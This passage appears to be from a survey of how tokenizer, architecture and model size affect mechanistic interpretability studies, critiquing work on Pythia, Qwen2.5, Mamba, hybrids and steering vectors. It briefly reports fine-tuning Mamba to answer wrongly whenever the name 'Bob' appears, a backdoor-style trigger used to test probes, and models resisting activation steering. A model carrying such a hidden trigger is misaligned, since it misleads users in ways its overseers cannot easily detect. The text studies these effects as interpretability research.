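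Another reason to keep the answer short is that, according to *Query Circuits* (2025), all existing circuit-discovery methods are limited to single-token answers. A longer answer requires several forward passes, and a component can affect the second token both directly and through its influence on the first. Nobody had worked out how to divide a component's effect between these two routes.

Using only single-token names limits the claims a circuit study can support. For their version of the IOI task, Mueller and colleagues used 166 English first names, after checking that each was a single token in every model they tested. Adding a model can only shrink such a list, because each name has to be in every model's vocabulary. The remaining names are mostly common ones, since tokenizers give whole tokens to strings that occur often in their training text.

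A circuit found with these names may therefore be specific to common names. Merullo and colleagues showed that a method can work well on frequent facts and fail on rare ones that the model still gets right. Having its own token can also affect a word's probability directly. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) cites an experiment in which a model gave a string up to 17 times the probability when it was in the vocabulary as one token than when it was represented as two.

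A name such as "Dursley" also requires steps that a single-token name doesn't. The model has to combine "D", "urs" and "ley" into a representation of one person, detect a repetition that spans three positions, and then copy the pieces in order. The heads that copy "Mary" might perform some of these steps, but a study that excludes split names can't test whether they do.

Filtering is still useful when a researcher wants to rule out the tokenizer as the cause of a difference between models. Choe and colleagues used single-token subjects in this way when they compared fact recall in Qwen2.5 and other models. For a claim about a task in general, a sensible second step is to run the finished circuit on names that split. One can score a longer answer by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

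$$\log p(\text{answer}) = \sum_i \log p(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

This tests whether the circuit supports the whole answer, but it doesn't show which component was responsible for which token. The paper should also report how many candidate words the filter removed.

### Models that differ only in their tokenizer

Until recently, researchers testing whether a circuit depended on the tokenizer had to train new models or compare model families that differed in many other ways. In 2026, Meister released *Tokenizer ablations*, a collection of 220 models trained from scratch with 94 tokenizers. Within each of the groups below, the models have the same architecture and optimiser settings, and were trained on the same documents in the same order.

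| Models | Parameters | Training tokens | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 1.27 billion | 9.2 billion | Web text in many languages, mathematics and code |
| 69 | 1.27 billion | 20 billion | Mostly mathematics and code |
| 18 | 0.60 billion | 3.5 billion | As in the first group |
| 18 | 0.38 billion | 3.5 billion | As in the first group |
| 18 | 0.22 billion | 3.5 billion | As in the first group |

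The tokenizers differ in their algorithm, their training text and their rules for where a token may end. One design comes in five vocabulary sizes, from 64,000 to 200,000 tokens. Some tokenizers group digits in threes from the left, so that 12345 becomes 123 and 45, while others group them from the right, as 12 and 345. Meister also found that none of the tokenizers built with the UnigramLM algorithm learned any multi-digit tokens, even where the rules allowed them.

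The collection includes pairs of tokenizers that could be used to test the findings about digits in larger models. For example, two tokenizers were trained on the same text and use the same rule for grouping digits from the right, but one learned three-digit tokens and the other, built with UnigramLM, learned only single digits. The 69 models trained mostly on mathematics and code are better for this test, because the others didn't learn to solve mathematical problems. The pair is an imperfect test because the algorithm also changes how the tokenizer splits words.

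In Meister's results, tokenizers that grouped digits well tended to produce models that scored lower on a test of English grammar, which has nothing to do with digits. This is probably because the UnigramLM models did well on grammar and also happened to score poorly on the digit measure. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) tested three other sets of models and reached the conclusion in its title, which is another reason to doubt simple explanations based on one tokenizer feature.

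So far, Meister has used the collection to study the models' performance, not their internals. Interpretability researchers who use the models need to add a special token to the start of every text, because the tokenizer doesn't add it and the models weren't trained on text without it. A context window of the same length also holds more text with some tokenizers than with others, which could affect how often tokens repeat within the window, and so when induction heads form.

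The architecture also includes an unusual component that mixes information from the previous token into the current one, as previous-token heads do in GPT-2 and Pythia. If these models have fewer such heads, the reason may be that component rather than the tokenizer. Comparisons within the collection avoid this problem because all the models have the component, but a comparison with Pythia would not. The collection's index lists each model's seed, so researchers can check whether a tokenizer has repeat runs before attributing a difference between two models to the tokenizer.

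## Choosing the architecture

Circuit studies often count attention heads, but what counts as one head depends on the architecture. GPT-2 and Pythia use standard multi-head attention, in which every head has its own queries, keys and values. If a layer has $h$ heads that work with vectors of length $d$, head $i$ computes

$$\text{Attn}_i=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_iK_i^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V_i$$

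where $Q_i$, $K_i$ and $V_i$ hold the query, key and value vectors for all positions. While it writes, the model has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, which becomes expensive for long texts. Grouped-query attention saves memory by letting several query heads share one key-value head. With $n_{kv}$ key-value heads, and counting heads from 0,

$$\text{Attn}_i=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_iK_{\lfloor i/r\rfloor}^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V_{\lfloor i/r\rfloor},\qquad r=\frac{h}{n_{kv}}$$

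Qwen2.5 1.5B has 12 query heads and two key-value heads in each layer, so $r=6$. Query heads 0 to 5 share one set of keys and values, and heads 6 to 11 share the other. The six heads in a group can still attend to different tokens, because their queries differ. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 also use grouped-query attention.

### Pythia against Qwen2.5

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that this sharing concentrates circuits in fewer heads and so makes large models easier to study. Venkatesh compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models on IOI, on copying from repeated random tokens, and on recalling facts such as the capital of France. For each task, he removed the most important heads one at a time until the model had lost 80% of its performance. The table shows how many heads he removed.

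| Model | IOI | Copying | Facts the model knows | Facts its whole family knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The two models of about 1.5 billion parameters needed 22 and 6 removals for copying, and 50 and 1 for the shared facts. Within Qwen2.5, the location of the most important heads also varied with model size. In the 0.5B model they were in layer 23 for IOI and layer 4 for facts, while in the 1.5B and 7B models they were in layer 0 for both. Removing the attention heads in layer 0 cut factual accuracy by 36% in the smallest model and by more than 90% in the other two. Venkatesh calls this a phase transition, but he tested only three sizes, with one trained network at each, so it could also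 be a peculiarity of the 0.5B model. He also writes that the 0.5B model needed eight removals on facts, but his table lists one.

A larger problem is that one removal disabled more heads in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia. Venkatesh explains in an appendix that ablating one key-value head in Qwen2.5 disables every query head that uses it. The scores fit this, since the five top heads for IOI in the 1.5B model were heads 6 to 10 of layer 0, which all share a key-value head. One removal there disabled six of the layer's 12 query heads, whereas one removal in Pythia 1.4B disabled one head out of 16.

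Counting query heads changes the comparison. For IOI, Qwen2.5 1.5B lost six query heads and Pythia 1.4B lost two. For copying, six removals could have disabled up to 36 of Qwen2.5's 336 query heads (11%), while Pythia lost 22 of its 384 (6%). Only factual recall still looks more concentrated in Qwen2.5, which lost six query heads compared with Pythia's 50.

The factual comparison is also flawed because Pythia had to complete a sentence, while Qwen2.5 had to answer a question. The "shared" facts were shared only among models in the same family, so Pythia's count comes from 84 facts and Qwen2.5's from 230. The choice of facts matters, since Pythia 6.9B needed 93 removals on one set and 4 on the other.

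The layer 0 head may be doing general work, like the components that recur in circuits for unrelated tasks, rather than anything specific to facts or names. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the same key-value head ranked first for both tasks, and in the 7B model the top heads for the two tasks had one in common. As a control, Venkatesh removed a random head from a middle layer, which did no damage. A more relevant control would be to remove the layer 0 head and measure how well the model still predicts ordinary text.

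Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, but considers grouped-query attention the simplest explanation. The fact-recall tests by Choe and colleagues give some reason to doubt that explanation, since Llama shares Qwen2.5's type of attention but not its recall pattern. Their tests don't refute it, because they measured something different from what Venkatesh did. Running his procedure on Llama 3.2 would be an easy next step.

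To settle the question, a researcher would train two models that differ only in how many key-value heads they have. Both would have the same tokenizer and number of query heads and see the same text in the same order, and each training run would be repeated with several seeds. Sharing key-value heads removes some parameters, so a third version could use wider MLPs to restore the parameter count. The researcher would then ablate the same units in both models, first switching off the output of one query head at a time and then of groups of six. If the grouped-query model needs fewer removals in both tests, sharing concentrates the circuit. If it needs fewer only when whole key-value heads are removed, the effect comes from the size of the unit.

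This is affordable for a well-funded group. *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling* (2025) reports on 1.2-billion-parameter models with various numbers of query and key-value heads, though it compares their loss, not their circuits. Converting an existing model is cheaper. In *Align Attention Heads Before Merging Them* (2024), a model with standard attention averaged 71.4 on eight benchmarks, and the best version with merged key-value heads averaged 68.5. However, a converted model inherits circuits that formed without shared key-value heads, so finding no difference between the two models would be weak evidence about models trained with sharing from the start.

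### One search method on six families

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia et al., 2026) describes CircuitKIT, a library that runs the same circuit search on many architectures. The paper uses it to find circuits for IOI and year-range completion in GPT-2 small, Pythia 1.4B, Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Microsoft's Phi-2, changing only the model name between runs.

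On a patching test, every circuit recovered at least 91% of the behaviour. A harsher test set everything outside the circuit to zero, and there the IOI scores ranged from 0.24 to 1.00:

| Model | Attention | Patching | Everything else set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | Standard | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Grouped-query | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 small | Standard | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Standard | 0.91 | 0.54 |
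| Llama 3.2 1B | Grouped-query | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Grouped-query | 1.00 | 0.24 |

These scores don't separate by type of attention. They also can't show which models have more concentrated circuits, because the search was set to keep 70% of the components in every model. Keeping that many components also makes the circuits look stable. When Seth and colleagues repeated the search on fresh samples of prompts, the average Jaccard overlap was between 0.80 and 0.92, but two random selections of 70% of the components would overlap by about 0.54.

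They also ran six search algorithms, only on GPT-2 small. One produced a circuit that scored 0.89 on patching and 1.00 on the harsher test, yet its top 15 components were mostly MLPs and included none of the heads from the original IOI study. A high score therefore does not mean that the search found the known mechanism.

### Where heads put their attention

Some newer designs change what an attention pattern means. An ordinary head's attention weights sum to one, so it has to attend to something even when it has nothing useful to move. Many heads then attend mostly to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b has an extra "phantom" position that can absorb this attention instead. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) reports that between 34% and 48% of the model's attention goes there. Plotting only the weights on real tokens, rescaled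 to sum to one, therefore makes the model's heads look much more active than they are.

A gate that can shrink a head's output has a similar effect. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that sinks disappeared when the gate depended on the current input, but not when it was fixed. But a small research model may not reproduce this effect, even with the same kind of gate. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), a gate lowered the attention on sinks only from 0.32 to 0.26, while runs without a gate ranged from 0.09 to 0.46 across seeds. The same kind of gate had cut attention to the first token more than ninefold in a 15-billion-parameter model. The small models had the gate but had not learned to close it.

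Multi-head latent attention goes further than grouped-query attention by computing the keys and values of all heads from one compressed vector. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) found all five induction heads of such a model in a single layer and suggests that the compression forces them into the same layer. It did not test a matched model without the compression, so this explanation remains a guess.

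### Networks without attention

State-space and other recurrent models have no attention heads to count. They read a text one token at a time and update a memory of fixed size. In Mamba, the best-known state-space model, each channel of a layer computes

$$h_t=\bar A_t\odot h_{t-1}+\bar B_t x_t,\qquad y_t=C_t h_t+D x_t$$

where $x_t$ is the input at token $t$, $h_t$ the memory and $y_t$ the output. $\bar A_t$ determines how much of the old memory survives and $\bar B_t$ how much of the new token enters, and both depend on the input. Before this step, a short convolution mixes each token with the three before it. The layers still add their outputs to a residual stream.

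Methods that only need a residual stream carry over well. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three of them on Mamba and RWKV, which are both recurrent designs. For steering, they compared Mamba 2.8B with BTLM 3B, a transformer trained on the same dataset. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most about 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in the transformer, and some behaviours, such as sycophancy, hardly changed in either.

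They also fine-tuned Mamba to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes trained on prompts without "Bob" could still recover the right answer from the activations, much as they could in the transformer.

The logit lens converts a middle layer's vector straight into token scores, as if it came from the last layer. In Mamba's early layers it returned the input tokens, because Mamba uses the same matrix to look up tokens and to score them. The other models in the comparison use two separate matrices. This difference had nothing to do with recurrence, but a researcher could easily have attributed it to Mamba's lack of attention.

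Circuit methods need more adapting. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied a 370-million-parameter Mamba with 48 layers that solves about 96% of their IOI prompts. Because Mamba has no attention heads, they intervened on whole layers, on the convolution and on the memory. They found that layer 39 was a bottleneck. Its convolution moved information about each name to the next position, and editing the representations there could make the model output a different name.

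Ablation also suggested that layer 0 was important. To see why, they blocked every layer from passing prompt-specific information between tokens, then restored layers one by one until accuracy reached about 90%. Layers 39 and 15 were needed every time, but layer 0 was absent from 82% of the sets of restored layers. In most cases, it was only processing each token separately. This is another reason for caution about layer 0 in Qwen2.5, where Venkatesh set values to zero. Swapping in activations from a prompt with different names would remove the information about names but keep the layer's general processing.

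SAEs allow a comparison that doesn't depend on heads or neurons. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained them on Pythia 160M and Mamba 130M, which share a tokenizer and training set. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature with the most strongly correlated activations. These correlations averaged 0.74, compared with 0.76 for a Pythia model trained from another seed and 0.81 for a second set of SAEs on the same Pythia model. On this measure, replacing attention with a state-space layer changed the features only slightly more than changing the seed did.

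The comparison slightly favours Mamba because it has 24 layers to Pythia's 12. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE on each layer, so every Pythia feature had about 590,000 possible matches in Mamba and only 295,000 in the other Pythia model. The closest matches were also mostly simple features that respond to single tokens, the kind that Heap and colleagues found even in randomised networks. For more complex features, correlations were usually between 0.3 and 0.8.

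Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) provide the most controlled evidence in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*. They trained small two-layer networks from scratch on identical data and varied the part that moves information between tokens. The networks had to recall which number followed a letter earlier in the sequence, so the answer to "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C" is 3. They corrupted the first C, then restored the original activation at one position between the two layers and checked whether the network gave the correct answer again.

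In the transformer, restoring the activation at the 3 raised the probability of the right answer from about 5% back to 100%, as expected if the model uses an induction circuit, in which the first layer records at the 3 that C came before it. In the largest Mamba model, the same repair had no effect. Restoring the activation at the final C returned the probability to its normal 90%, so the first layer had already done the whole lookup.

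Further interventions showed that Mamba's convolution links the key to what follows it, and the state-space part handles retrieval. Both steps happen within one layer. Without the convolution, Mamba could not learn the task. On a harder task, where the two halves of a pair don't have to be next to each other, a Mamba without convolutions did learn, using two layers as the transformer does.

The claim that "language models copy with induction heads" is therefore roughly true of Mamba if it refers to the two steps, but false if it refers to heads. In Trott's terms, the function carries over but the relation between components does not, which measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed.

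### Hybrids

Many recent open-weight models, including Qwen3.5, combine attention layers with recurrent ones, so hybrids are now an option alongside attention-only and recurrent-only models. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) concludes from ablations of three hybrids that only their attention layers retrieve information from the prompt.

*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) examines what the recurrent part of a hybrid model does. The researchers had Qwen3.5 4B and Falcon-H1 3B read a context, deleted either the attention layers' stored keys and values or the recurrent memory, and then asked a question. Without the recurrent memory, the models kept 64–98% of their accuracy at looking up items, but obeyed an instruction to answer in a given language only about 1% of the time. Without the keys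 and values, they looked up nothing correctly, but kept 70–80% of their accuracy at using the right language.

Deleting half of a model's memory puts it in a state it never normally enters, so a further experiment combined the keys and values from one context with the recurrent memory from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer's content came from the keys and values and its language came from the recurrent memory. In models that have both, a study of persona or instruction-following that examined only attention heads would miss the recurrent memory, which matters most.

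The division is less clean in other hybrids, so the earlier conclusion that recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval is too strong. *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) tested 12 models on two-step questions such as "The ball belongs to Alice. Alice is in the garden. Where is the ball?" In all 12, an attention layer was mainly responsible for turning "Alice" into "garden". But in some hybrids, writing a different fact into the recurrent memory after the last attention layer multiplied the odds of that fact by 1.3 to 2.7. Three of the seven hybrids in that test showed no such effect, and neither architecture nor training explained the difference.

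Mixture-of-experts models also complicate patching. As Barez and colleagues point out, changing an activation can change which experts later layers select, so a researcher can't easily separate the effect of the activation from the effect of using different experts.

### Models built to be read

Researchers can also choose an architecture because it is easier to interpret, such as the transformers with mostly zero weights described earlier. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained such models on Python code. In the sparsest, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. On 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss. Part of that gap may come from how circuit size is measured, because every non-zero weight between two kept units counts as a link and ordinary models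 have hardly any zero weights.

The circuits are nonetheless unusually easy to follow. One circuit, with 12 units and nine links, determines whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. An early MLP produces one signal for where the string opened and another for which type of mark opened it. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value, and so copies the type of mark to the end of the string.

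It is harder to say whether ordinary models work like this, but Gao and colleagues offer some evidence. Their sparse model tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The sparse model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is consistent with a shared mechanism, but long lists could cause other mechanisms to fail too.

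The second, more direct test used a sparse model trained alongside an existing ordinary one, with maps between their activations at each layer. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, then mapping that change to the ordinary model, made the ordinary model much more likely to write the other mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. Both used four-layer models.

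*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many single weights in sparse models have a meaning people can describe, and that far fewer do in Pythia 70M, an ordinary model. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of equal ability. Researchers can therefore use them to form hypotheses about ordinary models, but not to replace them.

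*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a model, Steerling-8B, that gave up much less performance for interpretability. An extra module just before the output expresses each prediction in terms of about 33,000 named concepts and a remainder. The model came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. But the module explains only the last step, and the layers below it are still a transformer that wasn't designed to be readable. The model is therefore better suited to studying which concepts influence an answer than how the model worked it out.

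### Are methods for one architecture enough?

Some researchers see no great problem with methods that work only on transformers. They argue that nobody yet fully understands how any network produces fluent language, and that working this out for the first time will be much harder than doing it again for a second architecture. It might also be enough to understand one model at each level of ability, provided there is a good case for using that model over others.

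The usual argument for studying several architectures is that the most capable future systems may not be transformers. Methods built around attention heads would then give a weaker understanding of those systems. A method that works on several architectures is also somewhat more likely to reflect what the network learned than a detail of how one architecture implements it.

The work on Mamba partly supports the first argument. Researchers found Mamba's copying mechanism quickly because they already knew from transformers what to look for. For the same reason, these studies could easily have missed any mechanism that exists only in recurrent models. Understanding one model per level of ability helps only if developers then use that model, and they have little reason to if it costs 100 times as much to train.

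Hybrid models are already in use, and a tool that examines only their attention covers only part of the computation. If a study is meant to inform work on hybrids, probes, SAEs and steering vectors on the residual stream are the safer first choice. A circuit of attention heads found in a pure transformer is best treated as a guess about which steps to look for in a hybrid.

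## Choosing the size

Most model families come in several sizes, and the smaller ones take less compute to study. But the model must be large enough to perform the task that researchers want to explain. If they run a circuit search on a model that is only guessing, the search will still return a list of components, but the list won't explain how a model performs the task. Tigges and colleagues left Pythia 70M out of their detailed analysis of IOI because it never learned the task. They also warn that circuits found in early checkpoints of larger models, when those models still performed poorly, generally mean little.

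### Checking that the model can do the task

The basic check compares the model's score with what guessing would give. If each of $n$ questions has $k$ equally likely answers, guessing scores $1/k$ on average, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{k}\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)}$$

A model that guesses on 100 four-option questions has an expected accuracy of 25%, with a standard error of about 4.3 percentage points, so it will score 33% or more about one time in 20. With thousands of questions, even a one-point advantage over chance can be statistically reliable, but that isn't enough for a circuit study, because the model has to be right often enough for an ablation to noticeably lower its accuracy.

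In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) give a good example of the check. They tested three sizes of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla language model on MMLU, a benchmark of about 16,000 four-option questions on subjects from biology to accounting. They scored each model on the letter it chose and, separately, on the answer text it assigned the highest probability.

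| Model | Right letter | Right text |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 1B | 25% | 27% |
| Chinchilla 7B | 26% | 32% |
| Chinchilla 70B | 68% | 65% |

The 7B model had learned some of the answers but couldn't pick the matching letter. To confirm this, the researchers wrote questions that required no knowledge, only matching a given string to one of four options. Only the 70B model beat chance. The smaller models divided their probability evenly among the four letters, so they had learned the format of an answer but not how to choose one.

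Overall accuracy can mislead when one answer is more common than the others. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Qwen3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right next word is "an" because "accountant" follows. The 0.6B and 1.7B models always answered "a". On a test where 80% of the sentences needed "a", they would have scored 80% without being able to tell when "an" was needed. Hanna and Ameisen therefore reported recall for each word, which is the share of sentences needing that word where the model wrote it. Only models with at least 14 billion parameters did consistently well on both words.

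The check also has to test the exact behaviour under study. In a similar task about dogs leaving a group, Qwen3 models below 14B could work out how many were left, but still wrote "there are 1 dog". Passing a subtraction test would therefore not show that a model can plan the verb.

### Four easy tasks in one family

Tigges and colleagues made the first broad comparison of circuits across sizes within one family. They used IOI and three other tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, giving a war an end year later than its start year, and matching a verb to its subject in phrases such as "The keys on the cabinet". They measured performance in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and searched for circuits in those of up to 2.8 billion, at checkpoints spread over 300 billion tokens of training.

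Their search estimated how much corrupting each link between components would reduce the model's performance. It then kept the fewest links that preserved at least 80% of that performance. They compared the circuits by counting the components and scoring the heads for known behaviours, such as copying a name.

Both the IOI algorithm and the timing of learning were similar across model sizes, with name-mover heads appearing after 2 to 8 billion training tokens. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn sooner. On IOI, the 6.9B and 12B models learned at about the same pace as the 160M model.

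The particular heads were less constant. In Pythia 160M, a different head took over late in training as the main one for continuing sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday". Circuits in larger models changed less during training but contained more components. The correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 for pronouns to 0.9 for years. Since larger models have more heads, a circuit can gain components yet take up a smaller share of the model, so a paper should report both the number of components and their share.

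These results are encouraging for anyone working on small models, but the choice of tasks favoured consistency. Tigges and colleagues deliberately picked tasks that small models can learn, and every model except the 70M one ended up performing about equally well. They found that a mechanism small models already have can persist in larger ones. Abilities that only large models have might work less predictably.

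### Circuit analysis at 70 billion parameters

Lieberum and colleagues studied one such ability, how Chinchilla 70B picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. The model has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each. They measured how much each head and MLP directly raised the score of the right letter, on six topics that the model handled well. Of about 5,200 components, 45 accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. Patching in the activations of those 45 components from a question with a different right answer recovered most of the model's performance on that other question.

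The most interesting heads were the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the correct answer's letter and copy it. They rely on earlier heads that move information about the content of the correct answer to the final position. Up to this point, the methods used on GPT-2 small had also worked well here.

Explaining what the correct letter heads represent was harder. The researchers could compress the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance, and guessed that these dimensions encoded an option's place in the list. If so, changing the labels shouldn't matter. But with random capital letters in place of A to D, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the effect. With the numbers 1 to 4, the model did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The representation therefore depended partly on list position and partly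 on the familiar letters. The researchers also had no satisfying explanation for why the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects.

Model size doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. Finding the components was laborious but possible, and explaining what they compute is difficult in small models too.

### Newer tests at larger sizes

Both studies are old by the field's standards, and recent work has tested other methods on larger open-weight models. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, examined the labels that language models write for SAE features. A feature labelled "diseases" should respond to a sentence about diseases in any language. Karne used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian can be written in either Latin or Cyrillic letters, and switching between them changes nothing else about a sentence.

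The test took features that responded to both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version, and whose labels described content. The miss rate is the share of cases in which such a feature failed to respond to another version of the same sentence. These are the rates at a layer roughly 85–90% of the way through three Gemma 3 models, all with labels from the same Gemini model:

| Model | Reworded English | Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
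|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 14.1% | 49.4% | 58.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.0% | 13.6% | 27.9% | 37.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.9% | 12.9% | 22.3% | 30.3% |

The order of the columns is the same at every size, but the Serbian rates in the 27B model are about half those in the 1B model. A researcher who studied only the 1B model would correctly conclude that labels fail most often on Serbian Cyrillic, but would badly misjudge how often they fail in the 27B model.

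The direction of a size trend can depend on the measure. The ratio of the Cyrillic rate to the Latin rate rises from 1.18 to 1.36, mainly because both rates fall while the difference between them stays at 8 to 9 points. The ratio alone would suggest a growing bias against Cyrillic.

Miss rates also reflect poor labels. When Karne checked 60 misses by hand, the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences. The SAE also varied along with model size, because each model had its own. All the SAEs had 16,384 features, regardless of the size of the model.

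Karne repeated an earlier part of the study, but not the label test, on Llama 3.1 8B, measuring how many active features two versions of a sentence share. Changing the script was the mildest change in both models, but it left an average overlap of 0.73 in Gemma 3 27B and 0.48 in Llama. The Llama SAEs differed in design and number of features, so the lower figure may have little to do with the model.

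Size sometimes matters less than model family. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) tested 17 models from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, and linear probes could read a city's latitude and longitude from the activations of every one. The models differed in how their neurons responded to numbers. Some neurons respond most to a particular number, while others respond steadily more or less as numbers grow. The first kind was common among the best number neurons in Llama, Phi and Mistral but rare in Qwen, even at the largest sizes. Ranking neurons by linear correlation, which favours steady responses, would have missed the first kind in every family.

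### Findings that appear only above some size

Hanna and Ameisen's study shows how a size threshold can appear in a model's internal features. They broke each MLP's output into features using transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. In Qwen3 14B, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote "a" or "an", and they raised the probability of "an". Switching off such features hurt performance on sentences that needed "an".

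The 4B and 8B models often failed the task, but they had some of the same planning features. Multiplying the strength of those features by five on failed sentences made the models much more likely to write "an". Without this change, far fewer planning features were active when the models failed than when they succeeded. The 0.6B and 1.7B models seldom had any active. The mechanism therefore developed gradually with model size, and models that failed the behavioural check had parts of it. Those models are useful for studying how an ability develops, provided the researcher doesn't present their circuits as the mechanism of a working ability.

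Longer-range planning was mostly missing even in Qwen3 14B. The model could often complete a rhyming couplet, but it rarely shaped the line in advance to lead up to the rhyme. Earlier work had found a clear case of such planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model. Someone who had studied only Qwen3 models up to 14B might have concluded that language models don't plan their rhymes.

A threshold can also depend on the method. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that probes found more information about upcoming text in larger models in all three families it examined, but that only particular sizes and architectures had places where activation patching showed this information affecting the output. The shift to layer 0 that Venkatesh reported between Qwen2.5 0.5B and 1.5B may be another threshold.

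The size at which a model gains an ability can also depend on its training data. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that only the largest Chinchilla model could pick the letter of the right answer because multiple-choice questions were rare in the training data, not because the skill is hard to learn. A smaller model trained on more of these questions might have learned it.

### Will steering weaken in more capable models?

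A 2026 essay, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, argues that steering vectors will soon fail. A model can recover from a weak vector, and a strong one makes it incoherent, so steering works only at strengths in between. If more capable models recover better, this range could shrink until no strength works.

The essay tested this on Gemma 3 models with the question "What type of bird is a caracara?" (a falcon). It added a vector for "owl" minus "hawk" at various strengths and measured how often the model said "owl", using five simple Python problems to track damage to its other abilities. The range of strengths that produced "owl" without damaging those abilities was narrower in larger models, and the largest models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. Two other questions showed a similar pattern in the three smallest models.

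This is an informal test of an especially hard case. The author suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly, which would make it hard to force a false answer but would not make other kinds of steering harder. Readers objected that the test used the simplest form of steering, and one who used a different method reported no clear limit up to Gemma 3 12B.

Other evidence for the forecast is suggestive but limited. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered refusal in models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and fitted the peak effect $y$ to the size $x$ in billions:

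$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}$$

This gives about 0.21, 0.09 and 0.08 for the three models. A curve with three adjustable numbers can fit almost any three falling points, so the close fit isn't evidence that the curve has the right shape. Even if the curve is right, it is nearly flat above 13 billion parameters and doesn't predict that steering will stop working.

*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compared OLMo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on a score that combined successful steering with coherent and varied text. The smaller model did significantly better in 8 of 16 set-ups, and the larger in 2. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.3 70B sometimes went off topic, then produced text acknowledging this and started again while the steering continued. The essay predicts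 this kind of recovery, but the 70B model did it in only 3.8% of cases, and smaller models did it less often.

By contrast, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that the average effect of steering grew about 3.4-fold from Pythia 160M to 6.9B, levelling off after 2.8B.

Wu and colleagues offer a reason for the disagreement. Researchers often add a vector of a fixed raw size, but the residual stream's own size differs between models. In Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B, the raw vector amounted to anywhere from 12% to 27% of the residual stream, with no steady relation to model size. They therefore scaled the vector $d$ to a chosen fraction $c$ of the residual stream $h$:

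$$h' = h + c\,\|h\|\,\frac{d}{\|d\|}$$

They also chose the layer and strength for each model using some concepts, then tested them on others. With raw vectors, a fixed layer and a simple measure of success, steering had seemed to grow stronger with model size. Correcting any one of these choices removed the clear trend. In the fully corrected test, the effect changed by +0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to +0.73. Steering still worked in all five models they tested between 24 and 72 billion parameters.

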